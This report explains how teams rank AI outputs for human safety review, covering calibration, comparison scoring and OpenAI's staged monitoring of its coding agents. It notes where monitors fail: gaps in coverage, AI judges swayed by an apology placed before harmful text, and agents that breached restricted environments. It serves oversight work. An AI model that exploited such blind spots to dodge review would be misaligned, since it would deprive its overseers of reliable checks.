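# Using human reviewer feedback to rank model outputs for safety review

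## Why safety reviewers need a ranked list

Ranking by reviewer feedback is a way to decide which of an AI system's outputs people should read first when looking for unsafe ones. An output is anything a model produces that may need checking, whether an answer to a question, a whole conversation, or the record of what an agent did. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running commands on a computer, as well as writing text. A reviewer is a person who reads an output and records a label, which is a decision about whether the output is unsafe under the review policy, the written rules on what counts as unsafe. The method uses existing labels to estimate which unread outputs most need to be read next. Much of it is older than today's AI systems and comes from lawyers sifting documents for court cases, analysts looking for anomalies in data, and moderators working through review queues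 at social media companies.

Safety reviewers need a ranked list because reading is slow and unsafe outputs are rare. If reading one output takes three minutes, a pool of 10,000 takes 500 hours, about three months of full-time work for one person, and 10,000 outputs is a small pool for a widely used model. When only one output in a hundred is unsafe, or one in a hundred thousand, reviewers who read in arbitrary order spend nearly all their time on harmless text. The order would matter much less if half of all outputs were unsafe, because reviewers would find plenty wherever they started.

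### A pool of 10,000 outputs

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 outputs, 100 are unsafe. The base rate, the share of outputs that are unsafe, is therefore 1%. The review budget, the number of outputs the team can read in the period, is 500, which takes 25 hours at three minutes each.

If the reviewers pick their 500 outputs at random, they read 5% of the pool and find, on average, 5 of the 100 unsafe outputs, give or take about two. They would have to read about 6,000 outputs to find 60 unsafe ones this way, and about 9,900 on average to find all 100, because the last unsafe output in a random order is usually very near the end.

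Suppose a ranking puts 60 of the pool's 100 unsafe outputs among the first 500. Two measures describe how well it did. Precision at *k* is the share of the first *k* outputs that are unsafe, so precision at 500 is 60/500, or 12%. Recall is the share of all the unsafe outputs in the pool that the reviewers found, here 60/100, or 60%.

| Order of reading | Unsafe outputs in the first 500 | Precision at 500 | Recall |
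|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 5 | 1% | 5% |
| The ranking in the example | 60 | 12% | 60% |
| A perfect ranking | 100 | 20% | 100% |

A precision of 12% is twelve times the base rate, and no ranking could have exceeded 20%, because the pool has only 100 unsafe outputs to fill 500 places. Reviewers will still notice that 440 of their 500 readings turn up nothing. With the pool and the budget fixed, a ranking that improves precision also improves recall, because both depend on the number of unsafe outputs found. Precision divides that number by the number of readings (60 / 500 = 12%), and recall divides it by the number of unsafe outputs in the pool (60 / 100 = 60%). If the budget grows, reading further down the list can only raise recall, while precision tends to fall. A team that read the whole pool would have a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the base rate.

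The team can calculate precision from its own labels as soon as it finishes reading. To calculate recall, it also needs the total number of outputs it was looking for, which is 100 in the invented example. A real team doesn't know that total and has to estimate it by sampling the outputs it did not read.

Accuracy is close to useless as a measure when only 1% of outputs are unsafe. A program that marked every output as safe would be right 99% of the time without finding any of the unsafe ones.

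### Why a list and not a filter

The team could instead read only the outputs that software flags as suspicious. The usual tool is an AI judge, a model that scores or labels another model's outputs. Suppose a fairly good judge flags 90 of the 100 unsafe outputs and wrongly flags only 10% of the 9,900 safe ones, or 990. The team then has 1,080 flagged outputs, more than twice the 500 it can read. If the flags are a plain yes or no, they don't show which outputs are more likely to be unsafe, and reading 500 of them at random finds about 42 unsafe outputs.

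With a ranked list, reviewers start at the top and stop when they run out of time, having read the outputs that ranked highest. If they get an extra day, they can continue from where they stopped. The team could instead make the judge stricter until it flags only 500 outputs, and that filter would do no worse than a ranked list cut off at the same place. But the team would have to adjust the filter whenever the reviewing time or the number of outputs changed, for example when two reviewers fall ill or a new release doubles the traffic.

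A ranked list can also reflect more than the chance that an output is unsafe. A rude answer and a leaked password may be equally likely to break the review policy, but most teams would want to review the password first. The priority score, the number used to sort the queue, can therefore combine the chance of a violation with the severity of the harm and the time needed to review the output.

### The review loop

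Before anyone reads the 10,000 outputs, each needs a risk score, an estimate of how likely it is to be unsafe. The score can come from an AI judge or from a cruder signal, such as a user's visible annoyance. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reported that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. AI judges made these assessments, so the figure depends on their accuracy. A doubling is also a modest gain. In the example, reading 500 outputs with twice the usual risk would find about 10 unsafe ones, compared with 5 at the usual risk, but still far fewer than 60.

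Software then sorts the outputs into a queue, highest score first, and reviewers read from the top. Suppose the first output recommends a dangerously high dose of a painkiller for a child. The reviewer checks it against the policy and labels it unsafe. The second output scored almost as high because it names the same drug, but its advice is sound, so the reviewer labels it safe.

The first of these two labels supports the guess that answers about doses are worth reading. The second is evidence that the drug's name alone had too much weight. The team uses both labels to update the scores, and the software sorts the unread outputs again. Answers that recommend doses move up the queue, and answers that merely mention the drug move down. The reviewers then continue from the top of the new order. In a real system, two labels will not change the order much, but a few hundred can change it considerably.

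The weakness of this loop is that reviewers label only the outputs they read, and they read only those that already have high scores. In the example, 40 unsafe outputs remain among the 9,500 that nobody opened. If most of them are of one kind, such as answers in a language that the AI judge handles badly, reviewers never see that kind, so no label corrects its low scores and reviewers keep being sent other outputs.

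The remedy is an audit sample, a set of outputs that the team draws at random and reviews whatever their score. Sampling 5% of the 9,500 unread outputs means 475 more reviews, which nearly doubles the team's workload, and the sample would contain on average only 2 of the 40 missing unsafe outputs. This is a very inefficient way to find unsafe outputs, but the team does it to get labels from the part of the pool that the ranking leaves unreviewed.

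### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI applies a version of this to the coding agents its staff use. In March 2026, it used GPT-5.4 Thinking as an AI judge to read 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The judge received the full record of each session, including what the agent saw, what it did with its tools, and the reasoning it wrote out. The more severe cases went to people for review within 30 minutes. The remaining traffic, less than 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local set-ups.

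Even when a model reads and scores nearly every record, human readers are still scarce, so a review team still has to choose what they should look at. Every later step also depends on the model acting as judge. This is a concern when the judge is the same kind of model as the agents it checks, because it may miss the same things they do. OpenAI also ran other monitors over each record, including older models, which gives some protection against a fault peculiar to one model.

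By the autumn, the route to a human reader had more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them in order: activation probes, a model-based reviewer (an AI judge, in the terms used here), an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and then human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes what happens at each stage. Activation probes are lightweight classifiers that examine patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms as a result. The AI judge receives everything the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the activity they let through. That 5% serves as an audit sample, and OpenAI can make it so large because a machine reads it before any human does.

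When the AI judge finds something suspicious, the investigative agent reconstructs the sequence of events. For sensitive workloads, another automated stage then compares the agent's record with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs. A person gets involved only after these automated stages. Where OpenAI has switched on paging, high-priority security alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes of the first alert. Internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to the AI judge.

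This process ranks outputs in stages rather than in a single sorted list. Each stage spends more computation per output on fewer outputs, and human reviewers, whose time is the most expensive resource, come last. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI also separates its investigators by purpose. Security investigators look for incidents that may need immediate intervention, while alignment investigators look for behaviour that deserves research even if it poses no immediate danger. The same record can be urgent for one group and of little interest to the other, so no single order of importance suits every team. In the outside deployments that the system covers, OpenAI does not routinely pass flagged cases to its own reviewers. Where the set-up allows, the system can pause the conversation and leave the user to look at what happened.

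A queue can only contain outputs that the monitoring covers, so incomplete coverage limits recall. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, a news report of October 2026, says that OpenAI's system could monitor between 75% and 94% of internal agent traffic, according to the research group METR. That range counts only agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as strong. The 99.9% figure from March referred to coding traffic, so the two are consistent, but coverage of agent traffic as a whole is lower. If the 100 unsafe outputs in the example were spread evenly over the traffic, no ranking could include 6 of them at 94% coverage, or 25 of them at 75%. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports OpenAI's own later claim that its expanded system covers all internal Codex traffic.

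Very low base rates are a harder limit. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, monitors may miss misbehaviour, and rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. If one output in 100,000 is unsafe, a pool of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, so even a perfect ranking would probably have no unsafe output to put at the top. The team would need a pool of about 300,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one.

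### Ranking a pool and ranking answers to one prompt

Developers also rank language model outputs for a very different purpose from safety review. They can have a model write several answers to the same prompt, sort them by quality, and release only the best. A reward model often does the sorting. Developers train it on people's judgements to give any output a number that predicts how well people would rate it. They also use reward models in training from human feedback, which adjusts a model to produce more of the kind of output people prefer.

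A ranking that works for choosing the best answer to a prompt can work badly as a safety review queue, even though both are built from human judgements, because an output's rank among answers to the same prompt is weak evidence of whether a person should read it. Suppose a model writes four answers to a prompt that asks for help with a poisoning, and all four are unsafe. Sorting them correctly still puts an unsafe answer first, whereas a safety team needs all four near the top of its queue, ahead of thousands of harmless outputs to other prompts. If the prompt asks for a soup recipe instead, the lowest-ranked answer may just be dull or leave out the salt, and no safety reviewer should spend three minutes on it.

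Ranking mistakes also have different consequences in safety review. When a developer releases only the best answer, the order of the third and fourth doesn't matter because nobody will see either. But if reviewers can read only 500 outputs, an unsafe output ranked 501st goes unread, and it may already have reached a user or taken effect. The ranking therefore has to be good down to the last output reviewers can read, and that cutoff can change from week to week.

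The techniques still overlap. A reward model built to choose between answers can supply scores for a review queue, provided its scores are comparable across prompts.

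## Turning reviewers' judgements into a score for each output

Scores are comparable across prompts when the same number always means the same level of risk. Reviewers can give the judgements behind these scores in several forms, and the form limits what the team can calculate from them.

### What to ask reviewers for

| Question to the reviewer | What the answer adds | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
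| Is this output unsafe? | A label with the same meaning for every output | A rude answer and a leaked password get the same label |
| How severe is it, from 0 to 3? | Separates bad outputs from worse ones | Reviewers need a shared idea of what a 2 is |
| Which of these two is worse? | Finer differences than a grade can record | Two outputs to read for one answer, and both may be safe |
| Put these outputs in order | Several comparisons at once | Reviewers must keep every output in mind |
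| Why? | Identifies the fault | Slow to write, and someone has to sort the reasons |

If a reviewer takes three minutes to read each output, comparing two outputs takes six minutes. Ranking five outputs takes fifteen minutes plus some rereading, and it gives ten comparisons, one for each pair. These comparisons are not independent evidence, because a reviewer who misreads one output can get all four comparisons involving it wrong.

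Written reasons take reviewers the most time, but they can identify faults that the software would otherwise have to infer. For example, "adult dose recommended for a child" shows which part of the painkiller answer was at fault, which an "unsafe" label alone doesn't. A person or another model has to sort these reasons into categories before they can change any scores.

A team can combine these forms. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) used 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour to test a new way of training OpenAI's models. For each pair of answers, three to five people independently graded each answer's safety from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), picked the more helpful answer and the one that better balanced help against harm, and wrote short reasons. In a controlled comparison, reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe (a grade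 of 2 or 3), against 87% for the old training method. The share of answers graded 0 fell by a third. A safe-or-unsafe label would have shown the three-point gain but not the one-third drop in the worst answers.

The reviewers in that study did not compare answers on safety alone, so their safety judgements have only four levels, which would leave hundreds of outputs tied in a queue of thousands. The reviewers also worked without OpenAI's policy, because the researchers wanted an independent view of what is dangerous. A team that enforces written rules would have to show its reviewers the rules.

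Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, combined an absolute judgement with a ranking. Seventeen pairs of students gave prompts to three small language models and marked the three answers to each prompt. They gave harmless answers 0 and ranked the harmful ones, with up to 3 for the most harmful. These marks are hard to use as scores for sorting a whole pool of answers, because a 1 can mean either the least harmful of three harmful answers or the only harmful one. Only the 0 means the same thing for every prompt, and the researchers used it to calculate that between 49% and 61% of each model's answers were harmful.

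### Training a classifier on single labels

To score the outputs that nobody has read, the team trains a classifier, a program that predicts the label from the text. A language model first converts each output into a representation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar values. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

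P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + …)))

The x values are the numbers in the representation, the w values are their weights, and b is a constant. A total of 0 gives a 50% probability that the output is unsafe, a total of 3 gives 95%, and a total of −3 gives 5%. The total is the log-odds of the output being unsafe, or the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it is unsafe to the probability that it is safe.

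Two invented features show how the sum works, although the individual entries of a real representation can't be interpreted this way. Suppose b is −5, recommending a dose adds 3, and naming a drug adds 0.5. An answer that does both has a total of −1.5 and a risk of 18%. An answer that only names the drug has a total of −4.5 and a risk of about 1%.

Training means finding the weights that make the reviewers' labels as probable as possible. Each label moves the weights in proportion to the error in the prediction. If a reviewer labels the first answer unsafe, the error is 82 percentage points and the weights for both features rise noticeably, but if the reviewer labels the second answer safe, the prediction was almost right and the weights barely change. With a thousand weights and only 60 unsafe examples, training can also find weights that match the labels by coincidence. Teams therefore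 penalise large weights during training and test the classifier on labels that were not used to train it.

Many teams train on a collection in which half the examples are unsafe, because a random collection contains too few unsafe ones. This makes the scores too high for a real pool. Suppose the classifier gives an output a 90% risk, or odds of 9 to 1. If the base rate in the pool is 1% and the unsafe outputs otherwise resemble those in training, the odds should be divided by 99. That gives odds of 1 to 11, a risk of about 8%. The same factor applies to every output, so the correction doesn't change their order.

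### Calibration

The uncorrected 90% was a badly calibrated score. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a model as calibrated when its predictions match how often the outcome occurs. For example, 80% of outputs with a risk score of 0.8 should be unsafe. A team doesn't need calibration to sort by risk alone, but does need it to weigh risk against severity or to predict how many of the next 500 outputs it reads will be unsafe. That prediction is the sum of the 500 risk scores.

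To check calibration, the team groups outputs by score and has reviewers label a random sample from each group. Suppose an AI judge gives 100 outputs a risk of 0.9 and another 900 a risk of 0.1, and reviewers find that 60 of the first group and 45 of the second are unsafe. The scores are 30 percentage points too high in the first group and 5 points too high in the second. The average error, weighted by group size, is 7.5 points.

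Researchers usually report a slightly different figure. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, define expected calibration error using the judge's confidence in its verdict, whether that verdict is safe or unsafe. In the invented case, the judge was 90% confident in all 1,000 verdicts and right in 915 of them, so the error is only 1.5 points. Its overconfidence on flagged outputs and its underconfidence on passed ones cancelled out. The first calculation is more useful for a review queue.

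In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) found a judge whose calibration depended on the kind of output. Hu tested a range of models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public benchmarks. The calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was 3 points on harmful items and 73 points on harmless ones. It flagged 85% of the harmless items, usually with confidence.

Human labels can correct the judge's scores, provided the team did not also use them to train the judge. The most direct method is to replace each score with the share of outputs at that score that people find unsafe. If 60% of the outputs scored 0.9 are unsafe, 0.9 becomes 0.6. This takes many labels, since even 100 labels in one score range only estimate the true share to within about 10 percentage points. Temperature scaling needs fewer because it estimates a single number, the temperature. It divides every output's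 log-odds by the temperature, so a temperature above 1 moves all the scores towards 0.5.

Hu fitted a temperature for each of six general-purpose models on half of the items and tested it on the other half. All six had been overconfident. Their temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6. At a temperature of 2.7, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.85, and at 9.0 it becomes 0.62. The labels came with the benchmarks, and half the items were harmful, so a team would have to refit the temperature on its own pool, using its reviewers' labels.

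Temperature scaling never changes which of two outputs has the higher risk, but it can reorder a queue ranked by risk times severity. An output with a risk of 0.99 and a severity of 1 has a priority of 0.99, ahead of one with a risk of 0.30 and a severity of 3, which has a priority of 0.90. After scaling with a temperature of 2.7, the priorities are about 0.85 and 1.27, so the more severe output comes first.

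Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged at any temperature, so it can't correct a judge that leans towards flagging everything. Platt scaling, a logistic regression with the judge's score as its only input, also adds a constant that moves all the scores up or down. Neither method adds information about individual outputs. A judge that gave every output in the example pool a risk of 1% would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't rank them.

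Scores can also be right on average but wrong for one language or topic. Suppose 1,000 outputs have a risk score of 0.2 and 200 of them are unsafe, so the calibration looks perfect. If 900 are in English and 150 of those are unsafe, the true risk in English is 17%. The other 100 are in Bengali and include the remaining 50 unsafe outputs, so their true risk is 50% and they belong much higher in the queue. A single temperature can't move them there, because it gives every output with a score of 0.2 the same new score.

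Calibration within subgroups as well as overall is called multicalibration. The team could fit a separate correction for each language, but it would have to know in advance which groups matter and have enough labels for each. MCGrad, a method Tax and colleagues built at Meta, searches for the groups automatically. It fits decision trees, which split the data by yes-or-no questions, to each item's features and the original model's score. The trees find combinations of these where the scores are too high or too low, and MCGrad corrects those scores. Correcting scores in one group can worsen calibration in another, so MCGrad repeats the process until results on held-out data stop improving.

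In live tests of 27 Meta models, MCGrad beat Platt scaling on 24. On a separate set of more than 120 models, it reduced calibration error for 86% and improved the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking quality, for 77%. The ranking gain matters here because Platt scaling normally can't improve ranking. The tests covered Meta's production models in general and don't show how well MCGrad would work on language model outputs, where there may be too few unsafe examples in a rare language for any decision tree to detect.

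Calibration also varies with the model under review. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models, AI judges trained to flag unsafe text. One of them, Llama-Guard2, had a calibration error of about 6 points on answers by the Qwen model and 39 points on answers by Zephyr. These guards are now old, but calibration is still worth rechecking whenever a developer releases a new model, because reviewers' labels on the previous model's outputs may no longer give the right correction.

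### Scores from comparisons

If reviewers compare outputs instead of labelling them one at a time, the team needs another way to get from judgements to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output i a score s_i and assumes that

P(i judged worse than j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being judged worse. The gap between two scores equals the log-odds of the result, so readers can work out small cases by hand.

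Suppose reviewers judge output A worse than B in 8 of 10 comparisons, and B worse than C in 6 of 10. The odds of A being judged worse than B are 8 to 2, or 4, so the gap between their scores is ln 4, about 1.39. The odds of B being judged worse than C are 6 to 4, or 1.5, so the gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41. Nobody has compared A with C, but the two gaps add up to ln 6, about 1.79. The model therefore predicts that reviewers would judge A worse than C with odds of 6 to 1, or 6 times in 7.

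Ten comparisons are weak evidence, because a result of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. The prediction for A and C also assumes that "worse" is a single scale. If A leaks a password, B insults the user and C gives a risky dose, reviewers may judge each pair on different grounds, and the gap between A and C may not equal the A–B gap plus the B–C gap. The team can check this by having reviewers compare A with C directly.

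For a large set of outputs, software chooses the scores that make all the comparison results most probable. An output that loses or wins every comparison has no finite best score, so the software needs a rule that limits extreme scores. The comparisons must also link all the outputs. If reviewers only compare answers to the same prompt, no chain of comparisons connects a soup recipe with advice on poisons, and their scores have no common scale. A reward model trained on such comparisons will score both, but its scores may not be comparable across prompts because the training data doesn't link them.

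Reviewers can't compare every pair of outputs, since 10,000 outputs form about 50 million pairs. Even 50 comparisons per output would mean 250,000 in total, which would take 25,000 hours at six minutes each, fifty times as long as reading every output once. Human comparisons therefore make sense for a shortlist, or as training data for a model that scores the other outputs.

Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, use the same curve on a different scale. A difference of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so the gap of ln 4 between A and B is about 241 Elo points. The practical difference is that Elo updates the ratings after each result:

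new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

Elo counts a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and K scales the change in rating. If two outputs are both rated 1,500 and K is 40, the one judged worse wins and rises to 1,520, while the other falls to 1,480. Elo gives more weight to recent games, which suits chess players because their strength changes. A stored output doesn't change, so if the team already has all the comparisons, fitting them together with Bradley–Terry makes better use of the evidence.

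Both methods produce only a relative order. Adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction the same, so no particular score marks the point where outputs become unsafe. Even if every output in the pool is harmless, one will still rank first. The order is enough for a team that can review only 500 outputs and wants to see the worst first. A team that has to decide when to stop, which outputs to block automatically, or whether this week's outputs are worse than last week's also needs an absolute judgement. Reviewers can label a sample of outputs at several points down the list, and the team can then use Platt scaling to fit a curve from the comparison scores to those labels. The team can also include some outputs with known labels in every round of comparisons to keep the scale fixed from week to week.

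### PatchBench

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) used comparisons to decide what people should read. They wanted clear examples of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer when it should refuse, so that researchers could test repairs. They put 15,314 prompts to eight open models and collected 122,512 responses. They kept only the responses that WildGuard, a guard model, classed as both unsafe and answering the request, which left 6,380 candidates.

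An AI judge then compared random pairs of candidates from the same model and picked the answer that was more harmful to generate, with instructions to look for directness, completeness and practical usefulness. Each answer came with its prompt, so the judge could compare answers to different requests on one scale. Each candidate took part in at least 50 comparisons, about 160,000 in all, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings with K set to 40. In earlier trials, the ratings had roughly settled after 40 comparisons per candidate. People then read the 200 highest-rated candidates for each model and kept the 50 most significant.

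This way, people read at most 1,600 of the 122,512 answers, or 1.3%. The share kept, 50 of each 200, doesn't measure precision because the researchers fixed it in advance. Missing a bad failure ranked 201st also mattered little to them, because they only needed good examples, while a safety team needs a complete list. Any serious answer that WildGuard wrongly discarded would never have reached the comparisons.

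Canesse and colleagues checked WildGuard against three human reviewers on 202 items, and it matched the reviewers' majority verdict on 92.6% of them. They were judging whether the model had refused, which is easier than judging how harmful an answer is. The result supports the later use of WildGuard to count refusals, but gives much less support to the ranking.

### How well AI judges stand in for reviewers

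Independent tests of AI judges on harder questions gave lower figures. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 models from 2023 and 2024 which of two answers was safer, or whether they tied. The judges agreed with trained human raters on 62% to 71% of 2,303 pairs. Random guessing would agree a third of the time. No single model reached 60% on self-harm, while the best reached 78% on child sexual abuse material. The raters had a detailed rubric and the judges had only a short instruction, which may account for part of the gap.

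Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also changed the wording of answers without making them safer. They put an apology at the start of an answer, left the harmful text intact, and asked the judges to compare the two versions. The correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with the apology almost every time. Command R tended to pick the version without it, and Command R Plus was hardly affected. In more realistic comparisons between two models' answers, adding the apology to one model's answers changed its share of wins by up to 15 points.

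Swapping the order of the two answers changed the share of wins by up to 29 points. A fake citation tended to make an answer look less safe. Length had almost no effect in the realistic comparisons, though many researchers had expected it to matter. Rewording answers to be longer with the same meaning shifted results by 2 points at most. For a review queue, the effect of the apology is the most worrying, because some models open with a refusal and then comply anyway. An AI judge misled by the opening would move such an output down the queue.

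Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results removes most of the position effect. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries of models that decide by majority vote. A jury of three models with opposite biases was less sensitive to wording than most single judges, but apologies and position still influenced it.

Juries help less when their members make the same mistakes. Atil and colleagues compared harmfulness rankings from three large models and the students, using a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The models scored 0.53 to 0.60 against the students and 0.70 to 0.79 against each other. The students also found more answers harmful than any of the models did. When three AI judges agree that an output is harmless, they may therefore all be missing the same harm, and the output will stay low in the queue whichever judge's score is used.

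Newer models do much better on at least one test. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 label 150 items under the benchmarks' own policies. Their agreement with the existing labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.89 and 0.87. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and on a set that is half harmful these values mean matching about 94% of the labels. The improvement over 62% to 71% is partly due to the task, since giving a yes-or-no label under a stated policy is easier than choosing the safer of two answers that may both be bad. The benchmarks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

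High agreement on a balanced test is also less impressive in a real pool. In Hu's main test, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini missed 19% of harmful items and flagged 10% of harmless ones. In the pool of 10,000, it would wrongly flag about as many safe outputs as the hypothetical judge that flagged twice as many outputs as the review budget allowed, and it would miss more unsafe ones.

Yuan and colleagues found that their human reviewers and AI graders agreed about which training method was safer. This is reassuring about averages over thousands of answers, where individual errors can cancel out. But a review queue depends on each output's score, so a team needs to compare its AI grader with its reviewers output by output, and separately for each type of harm. The team also has to allow for disagreement among the reviewers, which limits how closely the grader can match them.

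### What users notice and AI judges miss

Users judge outputs too, often without being asked. They write "that's wrong", repeat the question or correct a detail. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether such remarks give a model information it would not have found on its own. They had models revise answers with known faults, once with the feedback and once without.

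In the first experiment, the researchers planted the faults themselves. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command, so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. The larger of two models fixed 96% of the planted faults with simulated feedback and 86% without it, while the smaller model fixed 78% and 43%. With feedback from real conversations, the larger model resolved 89% of the problems, compared with 70% without it.

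The researchers then looked only at cases where the version revised with feedback had fixed the fault and the other version had not. A strong AI judge compared the two. On real conversations, it chose the corrected answer in 54% of cases when the smaller model had written the revisions, and in only 34% when the larger one had. The judge could declare a tie, but it often picked the answer that still contained the fault. It did better on planted faults, choosing the corrected answer in 81% and 55% of cases, respectively. Models were less reliable at judging whether a fault had been fixed when the fault was harder for them to find unaided.

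The figures for real conversations are not very reliable because they depend on another AI judge's labels of which answers had been fixed. Those labels agreed with human annotators' labels with a kappa of only 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted faults. The study also measured the quality of answers, not their safety. Still, some mistakes are also dangerous, such as a missing condition in a delete command, and a user who knows the database may spot one that the AI judge misses.

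A safety team can add this signal to the classifier as another feature. If a user's worsening mood doubles the risk, as OpenAI found for violations of its Model Spec, it adds about 0.7 to the log-odds in a pool with a base rate of 1%. Corrections that name a specific error might add more, but the team would have to estimate that from its own labels. Many complaints have nothing to do with safety. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter out remarks that reflected one person's preferences, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe, which left only 48% of the feedback.

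A lack of user complaints is poor evidence that an output is safe. Someone who asks for help poisoning someone and gets it has no reason to complain. If the classifier treated user satisfaction as a sign of low risk, it would rank those outputs lower in the review queue, so the team should test this signal separately on requests where the user may want the harm.

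## Deciding which outputs a person reads first

Once every output has a risk score, the simplest queue puts the highest risk first. Reviewers find the most violations per output read in that order, but it would put a long conversation with a 90% risk of rudeness ahead of a short agent log with a 30% risk of a leaked password.

### Risk, severity and reading time

A simple formula for the priority score puts the log first:

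priority = risk × severity / reading time

An output's priority score is the severity that a reviewer can expect to uncover per minute of reading. If a conversation has a 0.9 probability of containing rudeness, with a severity of 1, and takes 10 minutes to read, its priority is 0.9 × 1 / 10, or 0.09. A log that takes 5 minutes to read and has a 0.3 probability of containing a leaked password, with a severity of 10, has a priority of 0.3 × 10 / 5, or 0.6.

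In an hour, a reviewer could read six such conversations and find an average of 5.4 cases of rudeness, with a total severity of 5.4. In the same time, the reviewer could read twelve logs and find an average of 3.6 leaks, with a total severity of 36. Precision is 90% for the conversations and 30% for the logs, so a team that judged its queue by precision alone would wrongly put the conversations first.

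The formula only works if a severity of 10 means ten times as bad as a severity of 1. Reviewers' grades from 0 to 3 don't have this property, because they only put harms in order. If the team used the grades directly and gave the leak a 3, the two outputs would tie whenever they took equally long to read (0.9 × 1 = 0.3 × 3). Someone has to decide how many rude answers are as bad as one leaked password, and collecting more labels won't answer that question. The risk scores also have to be calibrated.

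Dividing by reading time pushes long records down the queue. If the suspected leak were somewhere in an hour-long agent session, its priority would be 0.05, below that of the rude conversation. This is a problem for teams that monitor agents, because long sessions give an agent more chances to do damage. One solution is for the AI judge to mark the suspicious passage, so that the reviewer can read for five minutes and continue only if the passage looks bad.

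### Why sorting is only approximately right

Choosing which outputs to read in a fixed time is a knapsack problem, in which someone packs a bag of limited size with the most valuable set of objects. Sorting by value per minute is a greedy method, which takes the highest-ranked item at each step and never revises earlier choices. It can miss the best set when items are large. Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes left and must choose between a log and an agent session. The log takes 10 minutes and has an expected severity of 2, or 0.2 per minute. The session takes all 60 minutes and has an expected severity of 9, or 0.15 per minute. Under the greedy method, the reviewer reads the log first and no longer has time for the session, even though reading only the session would have covered an expected severity of 9 instead of 2.

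The loss from the greedy method rarely matters in a large queue. If the reviewer stops at the first output that doesn't fit, the loss can't exceed that one output's value, which is small compared with the total value of 25 hours of three-minute readings. The reviewer can also finish a long session the next day. Errors in the risk scores will usually cause a larger loss than the greedy method does.

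### Putting fixable errors first

A team may also care whether a reviewer can do anything about a fault after finding it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, added this to the score:

review value = risk × affordance × impact / review cost

Affordance is a number from 0 to 1 for how readily someone can correct the error. The researchers calculated it by multiplying a score for whether the evidence shows what needs correcting by a score for whether there is a single clear correction. Impact is their term for what this report calls severity. In the main test, they assumed every answer took the same effort to review, so they didn't examine reading time.

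The researchers built 720 answers from 120 facts in two public datasets, one of questions about financial reports and one of scientific claims. Half were correct. The other 360 each contained one of five kinds of planted error, and the researchers chose an affordance and an impact for each kind.

| Planted error | Affordance | Impact | Affordance × impact | Left unread by the review-value order |
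|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 7% |
| Reversed direction, such as "rose" for "fell" | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Conclusion that doesn't match the evidence | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 63% |
| Scope distortion, such as "all patients" for "some patients" | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 100% |

The review budget was 144 answers, or 20% of the total. Sorting by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unread, and sorting by review value left 60.0%. No order could have left less than 60.0%, because 144 readings can cover at most 40% of the 360 wrong answers. Both orders were therefore almost perfect at finding errors, so this test could not show a difference between them.

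The two orders differed in how many wrong answers could be repaired. Park and colleagues counted a wrong answer as repaired only if it was among the 144 and a fixed rule could correct it from the evidence. The risk order led to about 43 repairs, leaving a share of 0.881 unrepaired, while the review-value order led to about 102, leaving 0.716. Both orders used the same risk scores, so the gain came entirely from the other factors.

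Those repairs come with a serious drawback for a safety team. The review-value order left every scope distortion unread, although the researchers had rated this error as twice as harmful as a wrong number. Weighting each wrong answer by its impact raised the share of harm left unread from 0.549 to 0.668. By the researchers' counts and weights, reading all 120 mismatched conclusions first and then 24 of the errors with an impact of 2 would have left 0.43 unread.

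In a smaller trial with 200 answers and risk scores from a language model, affordance appeared to be the cause. Ranking by risk alone left an impact-weighted share of 0.688 unread. Multiplying risk by affordance raised that share to 0.774. Multiplying by impact as well lowered it to 0.643, slightly better than risk alone.

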